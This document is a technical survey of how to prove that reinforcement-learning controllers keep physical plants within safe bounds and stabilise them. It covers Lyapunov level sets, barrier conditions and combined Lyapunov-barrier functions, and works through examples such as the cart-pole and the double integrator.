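# Proving that a learned controller is both safe and stable with Lyapunov functions and invariant safe sets

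## What has to be proved about a plant under a learned controller

A feedback controller reads the state of a physical system, called the plant, and uses that state to compute the plant's input, as a cruise control reads a car's speed and sets the throttle. Reinforcement learning finds such a controller by trial and error. A program tries inputs, usually in simulation, and adjusts the controller to increase a numerical reward. The resulting controller, called a policy, is usually a neural network. Such policies can balance, walk and steer, but training does not prove that the plant will stay within its limits or come to rest where it should.

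Two older tools can supply a proof. A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, proves that a system settles at a chosen resting point. A forward-invariant set is a region that the system cannot leave once it is inside, and it proves safety if the whole region lies within the safety limits. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) reports that Perkins and Barto combined Lyapunov functions with reinforcement learning as early as 2002, and that the joint use of both tools has been the most active part of the field since 2022.

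### Plant, policy and closed loop

The state x is the list of numbers that fixes what the plant will do next. A standard example is the cart-pole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. Its state has four entries (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and angular velocity), and its input u is the horizontal force on the cart. In continuous time the usual model is

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

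where x' is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the motion of the plant when u is zero, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of input. Both f and g have to be locally Lipschitz, which means that over a short distance they change at most in proportion to that distance. A policy π sets u = π(x). Putting this into the model gives the closed loop, x' = f(x) + g(x)π(x), which has no free choice left in it. If π is locally Lipschitz too, exactly one trajectory starts from each state.

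Reinforcement learning mostly works in discrete time. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write the plant as a map from the present state x, the input u and a random disturbance to the next state x⁺. Without the disturbance, this is x⁺ = F(x, u). Sampling connects this model to the continuous-time one, because a computer measures the state at fixed intervals and often holds the input constant in between. A discrete-time proof therefore covers only the sampling instants, and a fast plant could cross a limit and come back between two of them.

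### Staying within bounds and coming to rest

The specification gives the safe bounds, which for the cart-pole might be a maximum distance from the middle of the track and a maximum tilt of the pole. Safety means that the state stays within these bounds at all times. Brunke and colleagues distinguish between policies that are only encouraged to respect the bounds, policies that respect them with a stated probability, and policies that always respect them. The proofs discussed here aim to show that a policy always respects the bounds.

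Usually no controller can keep the plant within its bounds from every starting state inside them. A cart one centimetre from the end of its track is still within bounds, but if it is moving towards the end fast enough, its motor cannot stop it in time. One therefore looks for a smaller set C inside the bounds that is forward-invariant, meaning that every trajectory that starts in C stays in C.

The second property is asymptotic stability of an equilibrium, a state where the closed loop remains if it starts there. By convention the equilibrium is the origin, x = 0, which for the cart-pole means the cart at rest in mid-track with the pole upright. Asymptotic stability requires the origin to be both stable and attractive. It is stable if for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a trajectory starting within δ of the origin never gets farther away than ε. It is attractive if nearby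 trajectories converge to it. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, calls the stability part "small overshoot". Attraction alone would allow a trajectory to start very close to the origin and travel far away before returning. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the closed loop converges to the origin.

### Lyapunov's theorem

A plant under a neural network policy generally has no formula for its trajectories, but Lyapunov's method can prove stability without one. The method requires a continuous function V on some region D around the origin, with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in D, that decreases as the plant moves. In discrete time, this means V(x⁺) < V(x) at every state in D except the origin. In continuous time, it means V'(x) < 0 at those states, where V' = ∇V·(f + gπ) is the rate at which V changes as the closed loop moves. We can compute V' at a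 state from the model without following a trajectory. If such a V exists, the origin is asymptotically stable.

Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, give the discrete-time proof, and its idea serves for both cases. Draw a small sphere of radius r around the origin. V is positive on it and has a smallest value there, say α. Now take the states inside the sphere where V is at most some β smaller than α. This is a level set of V, and it does not touch the sphere. To get out, a trajectory would have to climb from β to α, but V only falls. The level set contains a small ball around the origin, because V is continuous and zero there, so trajectories that start in the ball remain within r. (In discrete time the state jumps and might land beyond the sphere without crossing it. Since F is continuous and the origin maps to itself, a small enough β rules this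 out.)

This proves stability, but we must also prove attraction. V decreases along the trajectory and cannot go below zero, so it converges to some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay forever in a closed shell some distance from the origin, where V drops by at least some fixed positive amount at each step. After enough steps V would fall below c, a contradiction. Hence c = 0, and the state converges to the origin, the only point where V is zero.

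Sontag applies the method to a damped spring, x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is the position and x₂ is the velocity. The function V = (3/2)x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² gives V' = −(x₁² + x₂²), which is negative everywhere except at the origin.

The more obvious candidate is the spring's energy, E = ½(x₁² + x₂²), but it narrowly fails the strict-decrease condition because E' = −x₂² is zero whenever the mass is momentarily still. E therefore proves stability but not convergence. LaSalle's principle can often prove convergence in such cases. It applies to a closed, bounded, forward-invariant set on which V never increases. If S is the part of that set where V' = 0, every trajectory that starts in the set approaches the largest part of S in which a trajectory can remain forever. For the spring, with V = E, S consists of the states in the set with x₂ = 0. A trajectory that remains in S must also have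 x₂' = −x₁ = 0, so it must stay at the origin, and the spring therefore converges to the origin.

The set that LaSalle's principle yields need not be the equilibrium. In an example from *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023), every trajectory except the one at the origin approaches the unit circle. It therefore matters whether the Lyapunov condition in a paper on learned controllers uses < or ≤. Kushwaha and Biron use ≤ and add that convergence then requires a LaSalle-type argument.

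Even if V decreases throughout D, some states in D may lie outside the region of attraction, because a trajectory can leave D while V is still decreasing, and nothing is known about V beyond D. No trajectory leaves a closed and bounded sublevel set of V that lies wholly within D, so every state in such a set belongs to the region of attraction. If V decreases everywhere and grows without limit in all directions, the region of attraction is the whole space.

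### Nagumo's condition and the barrier condition

The set C can be described by a function h that is nonnegative exactly on C and zero on its boundary. In essence, Mitio Nagumo found in 1942 that C is forward-invariant if and only if h' ≥ 0 at every boundary state, where h' = ∇h·(f + gπ). This means that at the boundary, the plant must be moving inwards or along the boundary.

The boundary condition requires two assumptions. The first is that the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. For example, if x' = 1 and the set x ≤ 0 is described by h = −x³, then h' = −3x² = 0 at the boundary, so the test succeeds even though the state leaves the set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Barrier Functions* that an earlier statement of their main theorem omitted this assumption, although the proof relies on it. The second assumption is that trajectories are unique. In Nagumo's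 original paper, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, the boundary condition guarantees only that some trajectory remains in the set. Nagumo adds a Lipschitz-type condition to guarantee that all of them do. Under x' = √|x|, for example, a state starting at x = 0 may stay there for ever or leave the set x ≤ 0 along x = t²/4. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) makes uniqueness an explicit assumption of the theorem.

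A condition on the boundary alone is awkward to work with, since it leaves the controller no guidance until the last moment. The barrier condition extends it to the whole region:

h' + a(h) ≥ 0

Here a is a strictly increasing function with a(0) = 0, for instance a(h) = κh with a positive constant κ. Deep inside C, where h is large, h may fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks with h and reaches zero at the boundary, which is Nagumo's condition again. The choice a(h) = κh gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−κt), so a trajectory that starts in the interior never reaches the boundary. Outside C both h and a(h) are negative, and the inequality forces h to rise. Ames and colleagues stress that this is useful in practice, because the condition drives the state back if noise or a modelling error throws it out of C. The discrete-time counterpart is h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − η)h(x), with η between 0 and 1.

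Earlier work required h' ≥ 0 everywhere instead. Under that condition the state can never move closer to the boundary, so every smaller set {h ≥ c} is also invariant, and much harmless motion is forbidden. The function a removes this unnecessary restriction without losing generality. Ames and colleagues cite a proof that if C is closed and bounded, the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary of C, and some controller keeps C forward-invariant, then h satisfies the barrier condition on C for some a.

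### Neither property implies the other

The damped spring converges from every initial state, but it can still violate the bound |x₁| ≤ 1. If it starts at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1, the mass crosses the bound about 0.11 time units later.

Without damping, the system is x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁. The disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 is forward-invariant, and any nonzero state that starts in it circles the origin forever.

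Ames and colleagues relate safety and stability to a distinction that Leslie Lamport introduced for computer programs in 1977, between safety (bad things do not happen) and liveness (good things eventually happen). The two properties are connected because a level set of a Lyapunov function is forward-invariant. A Lyapunov proof of convergence therefore always gives an invariant set, though that set may extend beyond the safe bounds.

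### Certificates for a plant whose policy is still open

So far the policy was fixed. Often one wants a certificate before there is a policy, or one that survives further training. A control Lyapunov function is a V, positive except at the origin, for which at each state some admissible input u achieves

∇V·f + ∇V·g u ≤ −c(V)

where c is again an increasing function with c(0) = 0. A control barrier function is an h for which at each state some admissible u achieves ∇h·f + ∇h·g u ≥ −a(h). "Admissible" covers limits such as the greatest force of the motor.

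Both definitions require only that a suitable input exists, because that is all one needs to know about the plant. Each condition is a linear inequality in u, because the input enters the model linearly. At each state, the condition defines a set of permitted inputs, and by the theorems that Ames and colleagues collect, any Lipschitz policy that always picks from this set has the guarantee. A single certificate thus covers a family of policies, and a learning algorithm can search among them for the one with the highest reward.

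Sontag's example uses the same V as before for the undamped spring with a force u on it, x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁ + u. The derivative of V is −x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² + (x₁ + 2x₂)u. (Sontag prints a minus before the last term, a slip that does not affect the argument.) Wherever x₁ + 2x₂ is nonzero, a large enough u of the right sign makes the derivative negative. Where it is zero, the input has no effect, but the derivative is −5x₂², which is negative except at the origin. This shows, without designing a controller, that V is a control Lyapunov function.

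Some natural candidates for h fail the condition. For the cart-pole, the track limit is described exactly by h = p_max² − p², where p is the cart's position and p_max is the limit. Kushwaha and Biron encode the limit this way, with the opposite sign. The derivative of this h is −2pp', which does not depend on the force, so when the cart is at the end of the track and moving outwards, the condition fails whatever the motor does. A usable h must take the velocity into account, and it describes a smaller set than the bounds.

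Artstein proved in 1983 that for control-affine plants the existence of a differentiable control Lyapunov function is equivalent to the existence of a stabilizing policy that is locally Lipschitz away from the origin. His proof does not construct the policy, as *From Sontag's to Cardano-Lyapunov Formula for Systems Not Affine in the Control* (2024) recounts, and Sontag supplied an explicit formula in 1989. For a single input with no limit on its size, write A = ∇V·f and B = ∇V·g. The formula is

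u = −(A + √(A² + B⁴))/B

with u = 0 where B = 0. Substituting it gives V' = A + Bu = −√(A² + B⁴), which is negative. Where B = 0 the definition of a control Lyapunov function already makes A negative. Continuity of the policy at the origin itself takes one more condition, that arbitrarily small inputs are enough near the origin.

### Why high reward proves neither property

A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k for some discount factor γ of at most 1. Even if the reward penalises distance from the equilibrium, an optimal policy may not bring the plant to rest.

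A policy that is optimal for a discounted cost need not stabilise the plant. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a linear plant with two state variables, one input and a quadratic cost on state and input, for which the exactly optimal policy leaves the closed loop unstable at every discount factor γ from 0.02 to 0.12. The plant is stable without control (its state matrix has eigenvalues 0.97 and −0.97), so the optimal policy destabilises it. Let V*(x) be the total discounted cost from state x onwards under the optimal policy, and let x⁺ be the next state. Then V*(x) equals the present cost plus γV*(x⁺), so γV*(x⁺) < V*(x). If γ were 1, this would make V* a Lyapunov function, but with a smaller γ, V* may grow by any factor below 1/γ at each step.

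Discount factors around 0.1 are far below common practice, and de Brusse and colleagues note that the closed loop is always stable once γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the plant. For their example, a test from the literature that uses V* as the Lyapunov function confirms stability only for γ of at least 0.97, while their own relaxed test confirms it from 0.30. Learning adds another problem because an algorithm may find the wrong solution of the optimality equation. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) proves that at most one solution gives a stable closed loop in continuous time, and even that one exists only if the discounting is slow enough.

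Many algorithms for safe reinforcement learning limit the expected total cost of violations, which does not guarantee that every run is safe. If each violation costs 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes once in a hundred runs satisfies the constraint. Kushwaha and Biron note more generally that such constraints do not by themselves keep every trajectory in a forward-invariant set.

Simulations of trained networks also suggest that a good score is weak evidence of convergence. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines policies from several leading algorithms on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks. Trajectories that started 0.0001 units apart drifted far from each other, and some kept orbiting within a region of high reward instead of settling at one state. In the tasks with many state variables, all the algorithms produced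 chaotic motion. Some of those tasks involve walking or running, where no one expects the body to come to rest, so their results reveal little about convergence. But one of them only requires the figure to stand. These measurements come from simulation and prove nothing about other policies.

### The joint specification

The proof must show that there is a set C, inside the safe bounds and containing the equilibrium in its interior, such that every closed-loop trajectory that starts in C stays in C and converges to the equilibrium. It must also show that the equilibrium is stable. The conditions on V and h have to hold at every state of the region in question. For a neural network, this requires an exhaustive check, because no number of simulated runs covers every state.

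Even with unlimited inputs, C cannot always include every safe state if the policy is continuous. Sontag illustrates this with a dog that wants to reach a cat on the far side of an obstacle. Somewhere in front of the obstacle the dog must switch from going left to going right, and the policy jumps there. A neural network normally computes a continuous policy, which cannot jump and must therefore fail from some safe states.

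There are four main ways to meet the specification. The first is to find a Lyapunov function for the closed loop and take as C a level set small enough to fit inside the safe bounds. The second is to train a single Lyapunov-barrier function W, with one set of conditions that covers both safety and convergence. The third is to keep V and h separate and enforce both conditions at each state, provided that they are strictly compatible, so that the same input can satisfy both. The fourth is to replace the exact equilibrium with a goal region around it and prove that the state reaches this region without leaving the safe bounds.

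## Placing a Lyapunov level set inside the safe bounds

The simplest joint proof uses only Lyapunov's theorem. Level sets of V are forward-invariant, so if one lies inside the safe bounds, V is enough to prove both safety and convergence without a barrier function.

### The level-set theorem

Let V be continuously differentiable, with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 elsewhere. For some c > 0, let Ω be the level set of all states with V(x) ≤ c. The theorem has four conditions:

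- Ω is compact, which means closed and bounded.
- Ω lies inside the safe bounds.
- The closed loop is locally Lipschitz, so exactly one trajectory starts from each state.
- V'(x) < 0 at every state of Ω except the origin.

Under these conditions every trajectory that starts in Ω stays in Ω and converges to the origin, and the origin is stable.

To prove invariance, suppose a trajectory leaves Ω, and let T be the last moment up to which it has stayed inside. V must equal c at T, because if V were smaller, the trajectory would stay in Ω a little longer. Since c is positive, the state at T is not the origin, so V' is negative there and V drops below c immediately afterwards. The trajectory is then still in Ω just after T, which contradicts the choice of T.

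The trajectory also exists for all future time. A solution of a locally Lipschitz differential equation can stop existing in finite time only if it grows without bound, and this trajectory stays in a bounded set.

Convergence and stability then follow as in the proof of Lyapunov's theorem. For each b > 0, compactness keeps V' below a fixed negative number wherever V is at least b, so V cannot converge to a positive value.

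Compactness is easy to overlook. A closed set inside the safe bounds is compact if those bounds limit every state variable, but many specifications leave some variables unrestricted. For example, bounds on a cart-pole's position and tilt don't limit its velocities, so a level set could lie within those bounds and still be unbounded. Uniqueness of solutions matters less because V decreases along every solution. Ω would therefore be invariant even if several solutions started from one state, though the model would then not determine which of them the plant follows.

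### Plants that move in steps

In discrete time the state can jump over the edge of a set. It still stays within the safe bounds if the whole level set lies inside them, since V(x⁺) < V(x) ≤ c keeps the next state in the level set. This may not hold if one checks V only on some region D and keeps only the part of the level set inside D. Bof and colleagues state that this part is invariant, but that is true only if the next state also lies in D, which a decrease in V does not guarantee.

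A state can leave the safe bounds even when V decreases, as a plant with one state variable shows. Let x⁺ = −4x for positive x and x⁺ = x/2 otherwise, with the bounds −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Take V(x) = 5x for positive x and V(x) = −x otherwise. V decreases at every state except the origin, from 5x to 4x on the positive side and by half on the negative side. The level set V ≤ 5 is the interval −5 ≤ x ≤ 1, which contains every state within the bounds. But the state x = 1 jumps to −4, which is outside the bounds, while V falls from 5 to 4.

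*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) adds the missing condition. Let S be the states in a box B with V(x) < ρ. The condition is that x⁺ lies in B for every x in S. Because V decreases, V(x⁺) < ρ as well, so x⁺ is in S. If B lies within the safe bounds, S is safe. For the plant above, the condition holds up to ρ = 1.25, which makes S the interval −1 ≤ x < 0.25. Every state above 0.25 breaks the bounds at the next step, so the certificate misses only x = 0.25.

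The new condition also lets the edge of the box B cut through the level set. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier methods certified only the largest level set that fits inside the box, yet they also required V to decrease in the corners outside that set, which did not enlarge the certified region. Their example is the system x⁺ = x + 0.1u in the plane, with u = −x and V equal to the squared length of x. Each step shrinks the state by a tenth, so the whole square from −1 to 1 in both directions is invariant. The largest level set that fits inside the square is the unit disc, which covers 79% of the square's area.

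In discrete time, the level sets of a Lyapunov function can also have unexpected shapes. *Total stability and integral action for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) gives a linear plant and a valid Lyapunov function with a level set that cannot be continuously deformed into a sphere. The invariance proof still holds for such sets because it does not depend on their shape.

### A double integrator in a box

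The double integrator, x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = u, describes a unit mass on a line with position x₁, velocity x₂ and force u. Under the policy u = −x₁ − x₂ it becomes the damped spring from the previous section, so V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² again gives V' = −(x₁² + x₂²). Let the safe bounds be |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1.

V decreases everywhere except at the origin, so the remaining step is to find the largest level set that fits in the box. On the edge x₂ = 1, V equals 1.5x₁² + x₁ + 1, and its smallest value is 5/6, at x₁ = −1/3. On the edge x₁ = 1, V equals 1.5 + x₂ + x₂², and its smallest value is 1.25, at x₂ = −1/2. The opposite edges give the same values by symmetry. The largest level that fits is therefore 5/6. Its level set is an ellipse that touches the box at (−1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), with an area of about 2.34. The box has an area of 4, so the proof covers about 59% of it.

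Some of the remaining states are unsafe. At (1, 0.5), the mass is within bounds but moving outwards, so its position immediately exceeds 1 whatever force is applied, as with the cart at the end of its track.

Most of the box outside the level set is still safe, however. The plant can leave the box only through the sides x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1. The trajectory that just touches x₁ = 1, traced backwards in time, cuts off one corner of the box, and its mirror image cuts off the opposite corner. The plant leaves the box only if it starts in one of these corners, which together make up about 6% of the area. The policy therefore keeps the plant within bounds from about 94% of the box, and the level set certifies slightly less than two thirds of that region.

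### Building a quadratic V into the reward

One way to obtain V for a learned policy is to fix it before training. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2023) do this in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a positive definite matrix. They call the level set V ≤ 1 the safety envelope. It is an ellipsoid, so it is compact even if the specification doesn't bound some state variables.

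Their model of the plant is x⁺ = Ax + Bu plus an unknown error. The input is u = Kx + π(x), the sum of a fixed linear controller and the learned policy. Let Ā = A + BK be the closed-loop matrix of the linear part alone. They compute K and P together, so that the linear model shrinks V at each step at least by a chosen factor α below 1:

V(Āx) ≤ αV(x)

The envelope must also fit inside the safe bounds. It satisfies a bound of the form |d·x| ≤ 1 exactly when dᵀP⁻¹d ≤ 1. For the double integrator and the bound on x₂, this condition becomes 1.2c ≤ 1, so the largest allowed c is again 5/6. Both requirements are linear matrix inequalities, so standard software can find the envelope with the largest volume that satisfies them.

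The reward contains the term

r = V(Āx) − V(x⁺)

which is the value of V that the linear model predicts for the next step, minus the value that actually occurs. A second term can reward performance, such as low energy use. Combining r with the shrinking condition gives V(x⁺) ≤ αV(x) − r. If r ≥ α − 1 at every state of the envelope, then V(x⁺) ≤ α + (1 − α) = 1 whenever V(x) ≤ 1, so the envelope is invariant. This is a proof of safety only, because V may still rise near the origin. For convergence, Cao and colleagues use the stricter condition r > (α − 1)V(x), which has to hold away from the origin and gives V(x⁺) < V(x).

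The experiments used a simulated cart-pole with a position limit of 0.9 and a tilt limit of 0.8 radians. The linear model was deliberately poor and ignored friction, and the linear controller derived from it did not keep the cart-pole safe by itself. After 75,000 training steps, the combined controller kept the tested trajectories within these limits. A purely learned policy with the same network design and amount of training, and a reward of V(x) − V(x⁺), kept the cart-pole safe from a much smaller set of starting states.

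They also ran a quadruped robot on snow and on a wet road, at two commanded speeds on each. The combined controller kept the robot within its safety limits in all four tests, but kept it inside the envelope only in the two slower ones. In the two faster tests, the robot stayed safe even though the invariance that the theorem is meant to provide did not hold.

The weak point is the condition on r, because a policy can earn a high total reward even if r < α − 1 at some states. For the cart-pole, Cao and colleagues report that the condition held in the final training episode. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires tests covering the whole envelope and that they have no practical procedure for this. They also acknowledge that if the linear model differs too much from the plant, there may be no policy that makes the envelope invariant.

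### Turning a value function into a Lyapunov function

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) starts instead from an existing policy. Along with the policy, many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function J, which estimates the total discounted cost from each state onwards. J is a natural candidate for V, but discounting can let J grow along trajectories, as the previous section explained. The paper therefore adds a correction to J, called a residual.

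In a linear example that they take from earlier work, the plant is x⁺ = 2x + u, the cost is x² + u² at each step, and the policy is optimal for the discount factor γ. The closed loop is stable exactly when γ > 1/3. With a quadratic residual added to J, the standard test confirms stability only for γ above 0.809. To narrow this gap, Long and colleagues relax the requirement that V must fall at every step. They take a number of steps M and nonnegative weights σ₁, …, σ_M that average at least 1, and require

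(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M))/M < V(x)

where x_i is now the state i steps after x. V may rise for a while as long as its weighted average over the next M steps is below its present value. They call such a V a generalized Lyapunov function. With M = 2 and weights of 1.54 and 0.46, the test confirms stability for γ above 0.623, and with larger M the threshold approaches the true value of 1/3.

For nonlinear plants, they replace the quadratic residual with a neural network and use a second network to choose the weights at each state. They tested this on two swing-up tasks, where the controller must bring a hanging pole upright. In the pendulum task, the motor is too weak to lift the pole directly and has to rock it back and forth. With policies from three standard algorithms and M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 sampled states. In the cart-pole task, with policies from two of those algorithms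 and M = 20, it held at all 1,000,000 sampled states.

These results are strong evidence but not proof, because they come from samples. They also do not cover a ball around the origin, with a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole. The ball is excluded because trained policies often settle near the equilibrium rather than exactly at it.

### Safety when V decreases only on average

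If V may rise for a few steps, its level sets need not be invariant. One example is a plant whose state (x₁, x₂) moves to (2x₂, 0) at each step, with V = x₁² + x₂². Every state reaches the origin in at most two steps. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, which Long and colleagues use for one of their systems, the weighted average of V over the next two steps is 0.8x₂². This is below V everywhere except at the origin, so V is a generalized Lyapunov function. Yet the state (0, 1) lies in the level set V ≤ 1 and moves to (2, 0). If the safe bounds are |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1, the plant violates them before it reaches the equilibrium.

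Long and colleagues acknowledge that the level set is no longer forward-invariant and claim only convergence. Safety follows if, in addition, the next M states from every state in the level set all lie within the safe bounds. The weighted average can be below V(x) only if V is below V(x) at at least one of those M states. The trajectory is therefore back in the level set within M steps, and the same argument applies from there. The forward-invariant set is the level set plus every state that trajectories from it pass through in the next M − 1 steps. In the example, the largest level set that meets the condition is the disc of radius ½, which covers about 20% of the box.

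Long and colleagues train a policy and V together and check them exhaustively over a box. They require the next M states to stay inside that box, so their certificates also prove safety if the box lies within the safe bounds.

With constant weights, it is also possible to recover an ordinary Lyapunov function. Suppose the weights average exactly 1, and define

W(x) = V(x) + c₁V(x₁) + … + c_{M−1}V(x_{M−1}), with c_j = (σ_{j+1} + … + σ_M)/M

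where x_j is once more the state j steps after x. If we subtract W(x) from W(x⁺), almost everything cancels, and what remains is the weighted average minus V(x), which is negative. W therefore decreases at every single step, and its level sets are invariant. In the example W = x₁² + 4.2x₂², and the level set W ≤ 1 fits in the box and covers 38% of it, nearly twice as much as the disc.

In an appendix, Long and colleagues propose a different sum that weights V(x_i) by βⁱ for a small β. Their proof contains an error, and the example above is a counterexample. Their formula requires β < 0.2 in that example, and the sum then rises from less than 1.8 at (0, 1) to 4 at (2, 0).

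### How much of the safe region a level set can cover

The main objection to the level-set method is that it certifies too small a region. Safe bounds usually form a box, and an ellipsoidal level set inside the box covers at most 79% of it in two dimensions, 31% in four, 8% in six, and about 0.03% in twelve.

The certified region is even smaller when the equilibrium is close to one of the bounds. If the bounds on x₁ are −0.1 and 1, a quadratic V cannot certify any state with x₁ above 0.1, because V is symmetric about the origin.

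The usual remedy is to choose a better V. For the double integrator, the quadratic function V = x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + x₂² gives V' = −(0.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.8x₂²), which is negative away from the origin. The level set of V at 0.99 covers 78% of the box instead of 59%, and no ellipse inside the box can cover much more.

We can certify a still larger set by letting the box cut through the level set, as Yang and colleagues do in discrete time. With the original V, the set contains all states in the box with V ≤ 1.5. In continuous time it is invariant if the plant moves inwards or along the edge wherever the edge of the box forms part of the set's boundary. On the top edge x₂' = −x₁ − 1, which is never positive inside the box. On the right edge the set contains only states with x₂ ≤ 0, where the mass is at rest or moving left. The other two edges follow by symmetry. The set covers 87% of the box, while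 the policy is actually safe from 94% of it. This is not strictly a proof with one function, because the edges of the box serve as barriers with their own conditions. *Invariance Conditions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2016) gives exact invariance tests for polyhedra, ellipsoids and other convex sets in discrete time.

When the equilibrium is near one of the bounds, the invariant set can be centred elsewhere. *Polynomial Lyapunov Functions and Invariant Sets from a New Hierarchy* (2024) considers the plant x' = −x and the squared distance from a point x₀ other than the origin. This distance is not a Lyapunov function, because it is not zero at the equilibrium, but it can still describe an invariant set. For example, if x₁ must stay between −0.1 and 1, the disc of radius 0.55 around (0.45, 0) fits these bounds, contains the origin and is invariant. The disc is also a level set of a non-quadratic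 Lyapunov function V, where V(x) is the factor by which the disc must be scaled about the origin for its edge to pass through x. Under x' = −x, V decays like e^(−t).

Neural networks can represent level sets with far more varied shapes, and letting the Lyapunov function decrease over several steps enlarges the certified set further. Long and colleagues trained policies and certificates together for three systems, with M from 1 to 3, and checked the conditions exhaustively. The table gives the volume of the certified level set as a share of the box they checked.

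| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 7.4% | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 60.6% | 65.1% | 66.5% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

The pendulum's certified set doubles, while the other two grow by about a tenth. The pendulum's percentages are low partly because the box spans almost four full turns of the pole. The quadrotor has six state variables, and Long and colleagues use a quadratic V for it, so geometry alone limits the M = 1 result to 8%.

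A richer V is also harder to check. For a quadratic V, a short formula is enough to check whether the level set fits inside the bounds, but for a neural network this is one more condition to prove at every state. A larger M also makes the check longer, because it has to bound several future states instead of one. Under the given policy, the plant leaves the bounds from the last 6% of the double integrator's box, so no choice of V can certify those states. A policy that brakes harder could keep the plant within the bounds from some of them.

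## Merging the Lyapunov and barrier functions into one

Level sets work well if the safe bounds surround the equilibrium, as a box does, but less well if the unsafe states form an obstacle with safe states behind it. For example, if V is the squared distance from the origin and the nearest unsafe state is 1.83 units away, the largest level set that fits is a disc of radius 1.83. The proof covers no state outside that disc, even on the side of the origin with no obstacle.

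In *Stabilization with guaranteed safety using control Lyapunov-Barrier function*, Romdlony and Jayawardhana (2016) proposed adding a hill to the Lyapunov function V on top of the obstacle. A policy that always moves downhill on the resulting Lyapunov-barrier function W would then go around the obstacle on its way to the origin. Later work proved that no such function exists if the obstacle is bounded, for a reason that applies to every continuous policy.

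### Four conditions on W

Let Q be the set of unsafe states. W must be continuously differentiable on the whole state space and bounded below, and all its level sets must be closed and bounded. The definition adds four conditions:

- W(x) > 0 at every state in Q.
- At every state outside Q except the origin, some input makes W decrease.
- W(x) ≤ 0 at one or more states.
- The safe states with W(x) > 0 do not touch Q, even at its edge.

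The last condition surrounds Q with a layer of states where W ≤ 0.

According to the theorem, applying Sontag's formula to W instead of V makes the closed loop converge to the origin from every state outside Q without ever entering Q. The level set W ≤ 0 is forward-invariant and contains no unsafe state, so a plant that starts in it stays safe. If the plant starts at a safe state with W > 0, it would have to cross the surrounding layer to reach Q, and once it is in the layer, W can no longer become positive. Convergence follows as in Lyapunov's theorem.

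This method is attractive because it is simple. One function, W, is enough to prove both safety and stability, and an explicit formula gives the input at each state, whereas the main alternative solves a small optimization problem at every instant. W also stays finite at the edge of the unsafe set, while some earlier methods used functions that grow without limit there. *Stabilization with Guaranteed Safety of Nonlinear Systems* (Romdlony, 2018) describes those functions as complicated to construct. Researchers have since trained neural networks to serve as W.

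### Building W from V and h

Romdlony and Jayawardhana design a control Lyapunov function V and a control barrier function h separately and combine them as

W = V − λh + κ

where λ is a positive weight and κ is a constant. (They write W = V + λB + κ, with B = −h.) A plain weighted average of V and −h could move the lowest point of W away from the origin. To prevent this, they require h to have a constant positive value ε outside some closed and bounded set E that contains Q but not the origin. Outside E, W then differs from V only by a constant.

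The constants κ and λ depend on two distances. Let d be the distance from the origin to Q, and r the distance from the origin to the farthest point on the edge of E. Suppose V(x) lies between c₁‖x‖² and c₂‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin. Then κ is set to −c₁d², and λ can be any number greater than (c₂r² − c₁d²)/ε. In Q, h is negative and V is at least c₁d², so W is positive. On the edge of E, h equals ε and V is at most c₂r², so W is negative. The layer around the obstacle therefore exists. It surrounds the part of E where W > 0, which is slightly larger than Q, and the guarantee covers only states outside that larger set.

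This establishes every condition except the second, which requires that at every safe state other than the origin, some input makes W decrease. The construction assumes this condition. It may fail even if V and h each satisfy their own conditions, because the input that lowers V may also lower h.

Romdlony's thesis applies the method to two simulated systems. One is a mass on a spring with friction and a controllable force, where the unsafe set surrounds the state with position 2 and velocity 0. The other is a mobile robot that must avoid two discs. All fourteen simulated trajectories, eight for the mass and six for the robot, reached the origin and avoided the unsafe states.

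The second condition fails for the mass at position 1.1 and velocity 0.43, which is a safe state. The slope of W in the velocity direction is zero there, so the force has no effect on W. But the mass is moving towards the obstacle and up the hill, and W rises at a rate of about 34. The thesis checks V and h separately but does not check this condition for W.

### Why a bounded obstacle rules W out

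In the 2017 manuscript *On (the existence of) Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, Braun and Kellett proved that W can exist only if the unsafe set is unbounded. Their follow-up letter in *Automatica*, which had published the original proposal, concludes that the functions in the original construction cannot exist and that the published examples do not satisfy their own assumptions (*Comment on “Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function”*, 2020).

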